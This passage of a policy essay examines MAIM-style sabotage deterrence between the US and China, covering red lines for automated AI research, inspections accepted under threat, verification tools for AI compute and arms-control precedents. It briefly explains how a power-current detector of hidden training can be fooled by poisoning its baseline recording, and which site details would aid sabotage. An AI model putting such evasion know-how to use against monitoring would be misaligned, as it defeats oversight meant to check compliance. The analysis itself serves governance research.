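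A dispute over Anthropic's early warning threshold is even more discouraging. The company said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company expressed less certainty in the private version, and that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. If a company and an evaluator reading its private data can't settle whether it has crossed a threshold the company wrote, two hostile governments are unlikely to do better.

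Measuring staff productivity wouldn't help much. Anthropic has suggested that doubling overall progress by making staff more productive would take about ten times the productivity gain it currently sees, or roughly a fortyfold speedup of their work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fivefold speedup would be enough. A limit on productivity could therefore be off by a factor of eight even if no one cheated.

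The trend is still visible. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these abilities are getting harder to measure, but the change at Anthropic between February and August is obvious. The difficulty is in choosing a point on the curve to set as a limit. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concludes that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out, and that the available evidence comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases.

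Threats of sabotage are supposed to force rivals to allow inspection of their AI projects. MIRI objects that the argument is circular. A government can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't detect, and it can detect them only if the threat succeeds. It could instead threaten something else, such as assets unrelated to AI, until the rival allows inspection. MIRI considers this unprecedented, and states would have good reason to resist it as blackmail.

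### When could China have acted?

Suppose China had announced at the start of 2026 that it would sabotage any American company that began an intelligence recursion. Whether China could have acted on the threat that year depends on how it worded the threat.

| Wording of the line | The 2026 figures | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| AI does all the research on its own | None of Anthropic's measured work in August | No |
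| AI leads most of the research | 26% at Anthropic in August | No |
| AI leads a quarter of the research | 26% at Anthropic in August, under 1% in February | Yes, barely |
| AI completes half of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided | 46% at OpenAI in October | Almost |
| AI at least collaborates on most of the research | Over 90% at Anthropic in August | Yes |
| AI doubles the pace of progress | Between 1.1 and 2.9 times at Anthropic | Unclear |

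Under the MAIM proposal's actual wording, these figures would never have given China grounds to act. That clarity counts in favor of using the recursion as a red line. But China would also have had to hold back while the share of one company's research led by AI rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. A government that really feared American dominance would be tempted to reinterpret the red line it had announced so that it could act sooner.

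The companies don't share a definition it could borrow. Fortune (2026) describes recursive self-improvement, the older name for the idea, as AI building the next generation of models "with little human intervention". Anthropic reserves the term for an AI that designs its successor fully autonomously. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI maintains humans are "still central to AI development". But people can be central to a project while doing very little of the work. The third condition, clear communication, is the easiest of the three to fix because governments could pick a definition, though it would have to be one the other side could check.

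### The case for a vague threat

Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs a precise line. The United States has threatened a nuclear response to cyberattacks without specifying how destructive an attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Vagueness can even be an advantage, because a rival that doesn't know where the line is has to stay well away from it.

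They also point out that the law often uses deliberately vague words such as "reasonable", which still constrain people. They consider tax law, which mostly avoids such words, unusually fragile. For AI, they rely on talks to clarify the line and, if talks fail, on early sabotage.

This is a good reply to the claim that a vague threat can't deter, but the power grid is an easy case. States don't routinely black out their rivals' cities, so an attack on the grid already differs in kind from ordinary behavior, and the only uncertainty is how severe it must be to cross the line. AI companies, however, improve their models every working day. To stay well away from an unknown line, a company would have to give up much of its normal business, and it would probably decide instead that the line was further off.

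Early sabotage is also a poor way to explain a rule. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend attacks that leave few signs of intrusion, and note that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide sabotage. But if the victim blames a software bug, it learns nothing about what its rival will tolerate.

### Is a line that deters good enough for a treaty?

Deterrence can work even if two governments disagree about where the line is, provided both stay some distance from it. But a treaty has to settle that disagreement once one government accuses the other of going too far. A vague term like "reasonable" works in domestic law because a court decides what it means in each case, and later courts follow that decision. The United States and China have no such court for AI. Anthropic similarly says that any credible pause in AI development would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

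Some arms treaties use vague standards, with mixed results. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it sets no numerical limits and has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and still built up an enormous secret weapons program. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also defines banned chemicals by their purpose, but it adds lists of named substances, amounts that members must declare, and an inspectorate. A vague ban on "destabilizing" AI might do some good in a treaty like the Chemical Weapons Convention, where it could cover what the numerical limits missed.

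Even a precise numerical limit can be hard to verify. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground above 150 kilotons. The number was arbitrary, and each side had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves. American officials later accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, seismologists disputed the calculations, and the treaty did not enter into force until 1990. A ban on all tests would have been much easier to check, for the reason Schelling gave about gas. Still, an arbitrary limit can work once both sides have a good way to measure explosions.

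### Limits that negotiators could count

MIRI suggests drawing the red line earlier, at something outsiders can see, such as the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centers. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself contains much of the case for this. It reports a correlation of over 95% between the compute used for a model and its performance on standard benchmarks, and it recommends that governments track advanced AI chips the way they track enriched uranium. But it recommends tracking mainly to keep chips away from terrorists and smugglers, and doesn't propose a cap for the superpowers themselves.

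A limit on chip production would probably be the easiest to monitor, because few companies can make the best AI chips and they need large, specialized factories. It would also be one of the most disruptive. The same chips run medical research and ordinary office software, so a tight cap would prevent or delay many uses that nobody considers dangerous. It wouldn't affect chips already in use, so whichever country owns more of them would stay ahead. And because Taiwan is central to production, the United States and China couldn't settle the limit between themselves.

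A limit on concentrated compute would restrict how many advanced chips anyone could link together. It would apply to running AI as well as training it, which matters because a recursion consists largely of thousands of AI systems doing AI research at once. Countries would have to give up or accept supervision of their largest data centers, including those that mostly serve ordinary customers, and would lose some efficiency. The limit would also become less effective as developers got better at training one model across many sites.

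A cap on the size of training runs would cost the least of the three, because companies could keep selling the models they have and build new ones below the cap. EU law offers some precedent. It puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, though it doesn't forbid them. But outsiders can't see how large a training run is. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, 2,900 chips would reach 10^25 operations in 100 days. The building would look the same from outside if those chips did ten smaller, permitted runs in that time instead.

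The cap would also have to keep falling. The commenter on Delaney's review estimated that the computing needed for a given ability drops to a third each year. At that rate, a training run at the cap three years after signing would produce a model as capable as one that needed 27 times as much computing at signing. MIRI adds that developers can improve a model considerably after its main training, in ways they don't fully foresee.

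None of these limits has a natural mark like the one between nuclear and conventional weapons, but round numbers and the status quo can also serve as focal points. A ban on anything bigger than what already exists is about as conspicuous as a limit on AI could be, though the country that is behind would object to freezing its rival's lead. Banning only fully autonomous research gives up much less, which is presumably why it appeals to governments that want to keep most of AI's benefits. However, that limit is harder to see and much closer to the danger.

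The limits that suit a treaty best are also hard to enforce by unilateral threat. A chip factory is years and many decisions away from superintelligence, so bombing one would be even harder to justify as self-defense than bombing a data center, and a rival would have more reason to think the threat was a bluff. Defenders of MAIM can reply that the threat only has to bring the parties to the negotiating table, where they can choose a limit together. Hendrycks and Khoja do expect transparency to make limits at earlier stages of AI development possible. But a country could stay under a cap on chips and still pull far ahead with better algorithms. Its rival would then have the same reason for sabotage as before, even though the country had kept the agreement.

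## Can inspections accepted under threat be used to enforce limits?

Any limit two governments agree on has to be verified. MAIM's defenders expect inspectors to do this, and they expect the threat of sabotage to make governments let the inspectors in. But under MAIM, inspectors would also help maintain deterrence, which lasts only while each side can see the other's projects and disable them. Hendrycks and Khoja praise MAIM for keeping those projects "visible and vulnerable to each other". An inspector might therefore visit a data center to confirm that its owner is keeping an agreement, or to make sure that the inspector's own government could still sabotage it.

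### Two inspectors at one data center

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to cap the size of training runs, and China sends two inspectors to an American data center. The data center has 50,000 advanced chips and draws about 50 megawatts of power.

The treaty inspector has to check that the cap is being followed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides this kind of job into four parts. The inspector confirms that the owner's models and their outputs came from the work the owner declared, that they have the properties the rules require, and that the site's chips did nothing else. Somebody also has to confirm that the country has no hidden data centers where forbidden work could continue.

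Inspectors who support a sabotage threat have to assure Beijing that it could stop the project in time. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, argue that a regime of sabotage threats needs each country to notice dangerous work and respond faster than a rival could finish it in secret. Each country therefore needs visibility into its rivals' work and a working means of attack. Inspectors enforcing a treaty also want that visibility, but they have no use for a means of attack.

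| Fact about the site | For checking the cap | For disabling the site |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | Needed | Needed for a physical attack |
| How many chips it has | Needed | Useful |
| How much computing each training run used | Needed | Useful for timing an attack |
| Where the power and cooling lines enter | Not needed | Needed |
| Which software flaws the owner hasn't fixed | Not needed | Needed for a cyberattack |
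| Where the owner keeps copies of its models | Rarely needed | Needed |
| How quickly the owner could repair damage | Not needed | Needed |

The two jobs differ most obviously when the owner improves its security. If the company fixes a flaw in the software that runs its cooling system, the treaty inspector has no reason to care, because the company is still under the cap. But the military inspector has to report that the site is now harder to attack, which Beijing might consider a provocation.

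Software flaws are also awkward to inspect, because a government that tests whether one still works gives the owner a chance to find and fix it. Physical arrangements would last longer, and Barnett and Scher ask, but don't answer, what the "palatable and viable version" of putting bombs under each other's data centers would be.

The jobs overlap in the top rows of the table. Baker and colleagues mention in a footnote that the locations of computing clusters could also guide enforcement, so even an inspector concerned only with the cap gathers the start of a target list. This adds little for a 50-megawatt site, which satellites can find anyway, but more for a small site that nobody knew about.

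### Can the threat get inspectors in?

Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to accept some inspections under a rough threat, which would then allow a more precise threat to enforce a more precise rule. David Abecassis of MIRI called the first step circular, since China can't credibly threaten to sabotage an American recursion without inspectors to detect it.

This is a good objection, but it has two possible answers. China's spies would learn something about the research, and a threat based on that partial knowledge might secure partial access. China could also threaten to punish a refusal of inspections rather than the research itself, because anyone can tell whether inspectors were let in. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state won't cooperate, and that an agreement can make refusal itself a violation.

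This is hard to copy for AI because members of the nuclear treaty have promised to accept inspections, while the United States has made no such promise about AI. China would be attacking a data center because its owner refused an inspection it had no obligation to accept. China also wouldn't know whether the project was dangerous, since many harmless projects have reasons to refuse. So a government can use the threat of sabotage to enforce inspections if it is willing to attack projects with little idea of whether they are dangerous.

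Abecassis suggests threatening something other than the suspect project, which would avoid this problem. China might threaten to disrupt American payment systems until its inspectors were let in, and it could carry out that threat without knowing anything about American AI. This would be blackmail, and it would rely on punishment rather than denial, but Abecassis thinks the state making the threat might have no better option short of war.

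He also warns that anyone relying on openness obtained under threat would have to scrutinize it very closely. The need for such scrutiny may be the biggest drawback. A host that opens up under duress will show as little as possible, so inspectors need more access than they would with a willing host. More access also reveals more about how to attack the site, which gives the host a stronger reason to resist.

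Inspections imposed by force have worked before. After the First World War, the Allies supervised Germany's disarmament, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) finds that both British and French officials believed the supervision was effective. As the Allies withdrew that supervision in the 1920s, the British worried about losing sight of German forces. But Germany had little choice about admitting inspectors because it had just lost a war, and neither the United States nor China is in that position.

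### How much openness is safe?

Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals so rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though both would save money. They think the usual explanation, fear of cheating, is incomplete because a state can always dispel that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they like. States don't do this because the inspectors would see other things as well.

A deal therefore has to be open enough that cheating would probably be caught (the transparency requirement), but closed enough that the inspecting state wouldn't rather use what it has learned to attack or to build up its own arms (the security requirement). If meeting the transparency requirement takes more openness than the security requirement allows, no deal is possible.

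Their model puts the transparency requirement into a formula. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the inspected state has no reason to cheat as long as

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here τ is the chance that inspectors detect a secret program in a given period, λ is the chance that the program succeeds in that period, and k is what the program costs. S is how much better off the two sides are, taken together, under the deal than after it breaks down. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapon than after getting caught and punished.

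Suppose a secret program has a 10% chance of success in each period and costs 5, with S at 100 and G at 600. The right side is then 55 and the left side is 10 + 90τ, so the inspectors need at least a 50% chance of detecting the program. Suppose also that each percentage point of detection gives the inspecting state 1 unit of military advantage, and that it would break the deal if this advantage exceeded 70. The deal then holds at any level of openness between 50% and 70%.

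Adding a standing threat of sabotage helps in one way, because a cheat who gets caught has more to lose. If sabotage makes getting caught 50 units worse, S rises to 150 and G to 650, and the inspectors need only a 33% chance of detection.

But the inspecting state now has hackers and missile crews preparing to attack the sites its inspectors visit, so what the inspectors learn is worth more to it. If each point of detection is worth 2 units instead of 1, the most openness the host can safely allow drops from 70% to 35%, and the room for a deal shrinks from 20 percentage points to less than 2. If each point is worth 3 units, the ceiling is 23% and no deal is possible. These figures are invented, and with others the threat could leave more room for a deal than before. For that to happen, the threat would have to deter cheating considerably while adding little to the value of what inspectors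 see, which is hard to arrange when it is aimed at the sites they inspect.

Iraq between the two Gulf wars is the most worrying example. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but went on obstructing the most intrusive inspections. The United States was then trying to get Saddam Hussein overthrown. The Iraqi office that hid the weapons programs also guarded Saddam, so inspectors who investigated its secrets would learn how he was protected. The CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Almost all the obstruction happened at sites where inspectors could learn about Saddam's security. American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

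Saddam had more to fear than the owner of a data center would, since the plotters wanted to kill him. Still, the CIA infiltrated the inspections even though the inspectors worked for the UN. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state is complying, but they acknowledge that both sides would have to trust it not to share anything else.

A threat of attack doesn't rule out inspections altogether. Iran accepted extensive monitoring of its reactors and centrifuge plants in its 2015 nuclear agreement, when it had good reason to fear American or Israeli bombing. The agreement left out the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman think easy access to those bases could have given the United States valuable targeting information, so Iran might never have signed a stricter agreement.

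### What if exposure is the point?

A defender of MAIM could reply that these objections treat an intended result as a drawback, since the regime is meant to leave data centers exposed to sabotage. If American and Chinese inspectors each learn how to disable a site in the other's country, each government has a reason to leave the other alone. Both keep their missiles and hackers outside their data centers, so a country that lost its AI project to sabotage could still retaliate in kind.

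Inspections accepted under threat work best if both sides have about as much to lose. Rehman and colleagues pointed out that the country that is behind loses less when both AI projects fail. Mutual vulnerability to sabotage therefore protects the leader less than the follower. The leader's data centers are also the most important ones to open to inspection under a treaty.

In his chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists deliberate vulnerability as one way the United States might reassure China. He thinks vulnerability reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could do enough damage to matter. The American AI sector is so large, with so much spare capacity in so many private companies, that making it vulnerable enough would be difficult. Mueller also warns, "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure."

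Even if mutual exposure kept the peace, it would do little to enforce a limit. A company can leave its data center exposed to attack and still train a model ten times over the limit. The rival would know how to stop the company but might not know that it had broken the limit.

### Does AI fall in a "dead zone" for arms control?

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make a broader argument in the same collection, which would apply even without threats. They say AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look the same and both are so widespread that checking one exposes the other. The idea comes from their 2023 study, *Dual Use Deception*, on how technologies with both civilian and military uses affect cooperation between states.

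Nuclear technology has civilian uses too, but it mostly stays in separate facilities, so an inspector at a nuclear power plant learns very little about the country's tanks. AI models run in companies, ministries and armed forces, and Vaynman and Volpe think that checking how a state uses them would probably mean disclosing algorithms, training data and plans for their use. They conclude that an international agency modeled on the IAEA wouldn't work for the general-purpose models behind most AI products. They would prefer a cartel of leading states and companies that keeps military AI recognizably different from civilian AI.

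The dead zone may be less permanent than they suggest. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but failed to limit aircraft. Coe and Vaynman quote British officials complaining of "the narrow line between commercial and military aviation". Vaynman and Volpe now cite aircraft as a technology with a clear boundary between the two. Aircraft left the dead zone because their designs changed, and AI designs could change too.

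The argument also applies to some limits more than others. A ban on military AI would require inspectors to tell military models from civilian ones, but a cap on all large training runs would not, because it would cover both. Similarly, Coe and Vaynman note in a footnote that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. That would have been much easier to check, but a heavy sacrifice for their economies. A cap on training would be a much smaller sacrifice.

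Inspectors would still have to enter buildings that hold other people's secrets. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centers apart from other data centers and from sensitive military sites, so that close monitoring reveals fewer secrets. This seems like sensible advice for a treaty, but it would suit a saboteur just as well, because an attack on a separate site causes less collateral damage.

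### What inspectors can check without learning too much

American and Soviet negotiators faced a smaller version of this problem in the 1980s, when they wanted to ban intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that it couldn't accept them on its own territory. The two sides eventually settled on narrower inspections. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked identical from the outside. Coe and Vaynman describe how a sensor at one missile factory would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of the others.

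The same paper argues that AI has no equivalent, because no measurement can show in advance that a system will do harm. That is a fair point about harm, but an inspector checking a cap only has to know whether the chips are training a model and for how long, which is much closer to a physical measurement.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) reports a test of something like the missile sensor. Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of a single AI chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours while the chip idled, answered queries or trained a model. A detector learned the pattern of permitted work and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Earlier detectors had learned from examples of forbidden training,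 and one caught only 43% of cases when the operator used a disguise that wasn't in its examples.

The probe stays outside the chip and can't read the model or its data. It also gives an attacker almost no information about the cooling system or the unpatched software. A treaty inspector would therefore want this sort of tool, though it would be nearly useless to a military inspector.

The weak point is the recording of permitted work, because an operator who secretly trains a model during it can teach the detector to ignore training. Kimpson set the alarm threshold using 340 short stretches of permitted work, and adding 18 stretches of training made the detector miss one kind of hidden training completely, without raising extra false alarms that would have revealed the problem. Inspectors would therefore need some control over the machines while they record, which a government that fears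 sabotage will be especially unwilling to give them. The experiment used one chip and a very small model, and Kimpson didn't test an operator who adjusts how it disguises training to beat the detector.

Other tools are less developed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would record everything entering and leaving a data center's computing clusters, for both sides to check later. The design is still schematic. The device would sit on the main connection to the outside world, where a hacker would most like to have one, so the host would want to examine every component.

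The methods that governments could use soonest rely on people. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programs, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work need relatively little preparation, though nobody knows how effective they would be. They expect determined states could get around chip features, network taps and power sensors until the research improves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable now, but inspections take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video walkthroughs in which a remote auditor directs the camera, and calls them relatively invasive. A person walking around with a camera will see the chips and probably also the cooling plant and the guards. The tools that would reveal the least about how to attack a site therefore aren't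 ready yet.

None of these tools helps with a data center that the inspectors don't know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider finding such sites the part of verification most likely to fail as dangerous projects get smaller. They find that satellites can reliably spot sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 advanced chips. A site with 1,000 chips has the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. They can't rule out that an owner actively hiding a site could conceal 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

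By these figures, a cap of 10^25 operations would be hard to enforce, because about 2,900 chips could reach it in 100 days. A site of that size would use around 3 megawatts, well below what satellites can reliably find. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million AI chips in the world. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of them to their owners, but roughly a million might remain unaccounted for even after more tracing.

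Koopmanschap and Barten are more hopeful about new chips, because so few companies can make them that governments could track each chip from the factory. If that worked, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Under MAIM, that search would come after years in which each government had threatened to sabotage whatever the other admitted to having.

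## Is stability by threat the only realistic first step?

Someone could accept most of these objections and still support MAIM, on the grounds that nothing better is likely to happen. Hendrycks and Khoja argue roughly this when they call deterrence a "realistic organic pathway" towards transparency. Their argument has four steps:

1. Great powers will prepare to sabotage each other's AI projects whether or not anyone recommends it.
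2. No wary rival will accept a halt in AI development unless it can detect violations and stop them.
3. Governments will not build verification systems without a pressing reason.
4. So the realistic way to get an agreement is to shape the threats that will exist anyway, until both sides would rather open up than keep guessing.

The argument is strong because it requires so little of governments. They can distrust each other and disagree about the dangers of AI, as long as they prefer some visibility and leverage to an all-out race that each side treats as an emergency. Even a reluctant government might give way under pressure. Anyone who would rather start with a treaty has to explain why the United States and China would sign it, and what would happen when one of them cheated.

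Some critics accept part of this argument. Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, calls MAIM a necessary starting point despite its flaws. But he compares it to the early nuclear theory that paved the way for mutual assured destruction, so he concedes only that it could lead to a better form of deterrence, not that it could lead to a treaty.

### Will states prepare sabotage anyway?

The first premise is probably true of spying and hacking. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands prepare to disrupt rivals' technology even when the stakes are low, because that is their job. Barnett and Scher add precedents, including Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear program and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's.

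Delaney considers cyberattacks already normal but missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects far outside current norms. Barnett and Scher likewise note that past sabotage has typically happened during wars.

Preparing sabotage is also different from threatening it. A hacking unit that has found a way into a data center's cooling system doesn't want the owner to know, because the owner would fix the flaw. The unit will do this work with or without MAIM, but diplomats can't use it in bargaining until the other side is told about it. So a government would have to choose to turn its secret preparations into a threat, and the preparations being inevitable doesn't make that a good choice. Barnett and Scher also wonder whether repeated sabotage is viable, since each side will strengthen its defenses and the attacker may eventually run out of methods.

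### Can rivals hold back without sabotage?

The second premise is that a halt needs enforcement. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, offers a way to test this. Its model does not include sabotage, so any restraint that emerges has to come from something else.

Two countries each choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. They choose once, at the same time, and exactly one of them develops AGI. The winner gets A and the loser gets a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is less than half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

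The table gives the payoffs, with invented figures of 100 for A, 20 for B and 0.3 for x.

| What happens | A country's expected payoff | If c is 10 | If c is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 66 | 46 |
| Its rival accelerates alone | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 34 | 14 |
| Both accelerate | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 50 | 30 |

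When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does. Both therefore accelerate and get 50, although they could have had 60 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. When c is 30, a country whose rival holds back gets 60 by doing the same and only 46 by accelerating, so mutual restraint is stable and nobody has to threaten anybody. In general, restraint is stable when

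(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c.

The left side is what a country expects to gain by getting a head start on a rival that holds back. In the example it is 0.2 × 80 = 16, so the countries can restrain themselves if they think they would lose more than 16 by racing.

They might still race, though. Even when c is 30, a country that expects its rival to accelerate gets 30 by accelerating and 14 by holding back. Holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival is also holding back is greater than 16 divided by c. Each government therefore needs less confidence in the other when a race looks more dangerous. The threshold is 53% when c is 30 and 16% when c is 100.

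This is why Abraham and colleagues put so much weight on verification. Hendrycks and Khoja want a mechanism that can "detect and deny" violations. But if both governments fear a race enough, detection may be enough, because neither has much desire to cheat while the other complies.

Sabotage can help when the countries are less frightened. Suppose that c is 10 and that sabotage lowers a country's payoff from accelerating alone by 10, from 66 to 56. That is less than the 60 it gets by holding back, so restraint becomes stable. This seems to justify the defenders' confidence that threats can change a rival's calculations. But suppose the saboteurs sometimes hit a restrained country by mistake, lowering its payoff by 5 on average. Holding back is then worth only 55, so the country accelerates again. Any other penalty for racing, such as losing access to chips, would work the same way if it were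 large enough and aimed accurately.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, any of which could bring AGI. Each country can now punish the other for cheating by accelerating permanently. In the example with c at 10, suppose each country earns 5 per round while both hold back and 4 while both race, and a country racing alone earns 8. Mutual restraint then holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in the next round is below about 56%. Above that, the race is likely to end too soon for the punishment to deter cheating.

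That last result supports the case for MAIM, because the threat to resume racing is weakest just before the end of the race, when a government would most want another way to stop a country from cheating.

The model also favors cooperation by assuming that both governments agree on the size of the prize and the danger, and that neither starts ahead. In reality, a government that considers loss of control far-fetched would put c close to zero and race. Root is less optimistic about repetition. In Root's game for RAND, which does include sabotage, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but repeated play makes the competition worse.

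The second premise is therefore too strong. Wary rivals could accept a halt without being able to enforce it through attacks, if they can verify it and fear the alternative enough. If they mostly see AI as a prize to be won, they would need some penalty for cheating, which could be sabotage.

### How stable would a world of sabotage threats be?

The fourth step assumes that the threats can hold long enough to lead to an agreement. Barnett and Scher examine this in their survey for MIRI, which compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In the first, countries jointly build the ability to stop dangerous AI development and eventually use it. In the second, the American government races to gain control over AI worldwide. In the third, private companies continue developing AI under light regulation. The fourth, "Threat of Sabotage", closely resembles MAIM.

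They rate each scenario on four dangers, the last of which is that a harmful regime or set of values becomes permanent.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

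By these ratings, sabotage threats carry a higher risk of war than light regulation but a lower risk of loss of control. Barnett and Scher credit the regime with slowing AI down and needing little cooperation, but they call its stability "ambiguous" and think every scenario except the coordinated halt carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. MIRI has long favored a halt, so its low risk ratings for that option deserve some suspicion, but the ratings for the other three don't depend on it.

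The regime's stability depends mainly on timing. A country's breakout time is how long it would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. If a rival's spies need four months to confirm that this is happening, and the rival needs two more to disable the project, the breakout time has to be longer than six months. Countries could lengthen it by dismantling data centers or chip factories, much as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. But once AI systems can do AI research by themselves, a country with such a system might break out very quickly, even with few chips. Countries might then have to delete their best models, which would be hard to verify.

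Most of these repairs require agreements. Barnett and Scher think early agreements against secrecy may be critical for either a Threat of Sabotage regime or a coordinated halt, because otherwise neither side could be sure that the other had no undetectable project. If they are right, this weakens the claim that threats are the first step, because states would need some cooperation before the threats became stable enough to build on.

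With enough monitoring and few enough chips, the regime would look a lot like a coordinated halt, so MIRI's analysis does allow for the path that Hendrycks and Khoja describe. Barnett and Scher leave open what would move countries along it. They suggest credible promises of non-aggression and a way to share AI's benefits, both of which would work by reassuring a rival. They also warn that a deal to end the struggle for dominance wouldn't make AI safe, since the United States and China might still rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons.

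### Did deterrence come first in the Cold War?

The Cold War is the best precedent for moving from threats to treaties. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb in 1949, and the superpowers relied on deterrence for more than 20 years before signing two arms agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each of them two missile-defense sites, and the SALT I interim agreement froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years.

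How these agreements were checked also fits the defenders' account. The two sides relied mainly on reconnaissance satellites, which both had developed to spy on each other and find targets. Hendrycks and Khoja expect AI verification to grow out of spying in much the same way.

But the long delay suggests that deterrence alone was not enough. Among other changes in the meantime, both sides built nuclear forces that could survive an attack. American missile submarines began patrolling in 1960, and the Soviet Union had comparable ones by the end of the decade. After that, neither side could hope to disarm the other, and a few hidden missiles would not have decided a war. Each could therefore accept a freeze and trust its satellites to reveal any large violation in time. The ABM Treaty reinforced this by limiting the defenses that might have blocked a retaliatory strike.

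Survivable forces were one of several causes. The Soviet Union had also caught up in missile numbers, both countries wanted to save money, and satellites had made it possible to check compliance. Still, it is hard to imagine either government signing if it had thought that a small amount of cheating could leave it defenseless.

MAIM has no equivalent of this safety margin. It keeps AI projects exposed to sabotage, and a government that discovers a violation a few months late might never recover. The great powers still have their submarines, as MAIM's defenders could reply, but the argument for MAIM begins with the fear that superintelligence would make those submarines useless. A country has much less reason to sabotage anyone if its submarines still guarantee its survival, and without that guarantee, one of the main conditions that made the 1972 agreements possible is missing.

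Those agreements also did not rely on attacking the weapons they limited. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. A government that suspected cheating could complain to a joint commission, and could withdraw on six months' notice and start building again. Withdrawing to build again is close to the punishment in the repeated version of RAND's model, where a country responds to cheating by resuming the race.

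The Cold War also produced a halt in nuclear testing that nobody could enforce. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty, and the pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. Defenders of MAIM can fairly cite the Soviet resumption, but the halt began without enforcement, which counts against their second premise.

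The next agreements came in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, when the superpowers set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. This supports the third premise, that governments need a pressing reason to act. But it is a poor argument for using threats to create one, because the crisis could easily have ended in nuclear war.

### What have the United States and China agreed so far?

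The diplomacy of 2026 gives some idea of how far the US and Chinese governments will go toward an AI agreement without a declared policy of sabotage. They started from very little. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports that after Trump and Xi met in Beijing that spring, neither government's summary mentioned competition over technology.

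They went further in September, when Xi visited Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The name is misleading, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The Chinese statement called it an AI dialogue. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

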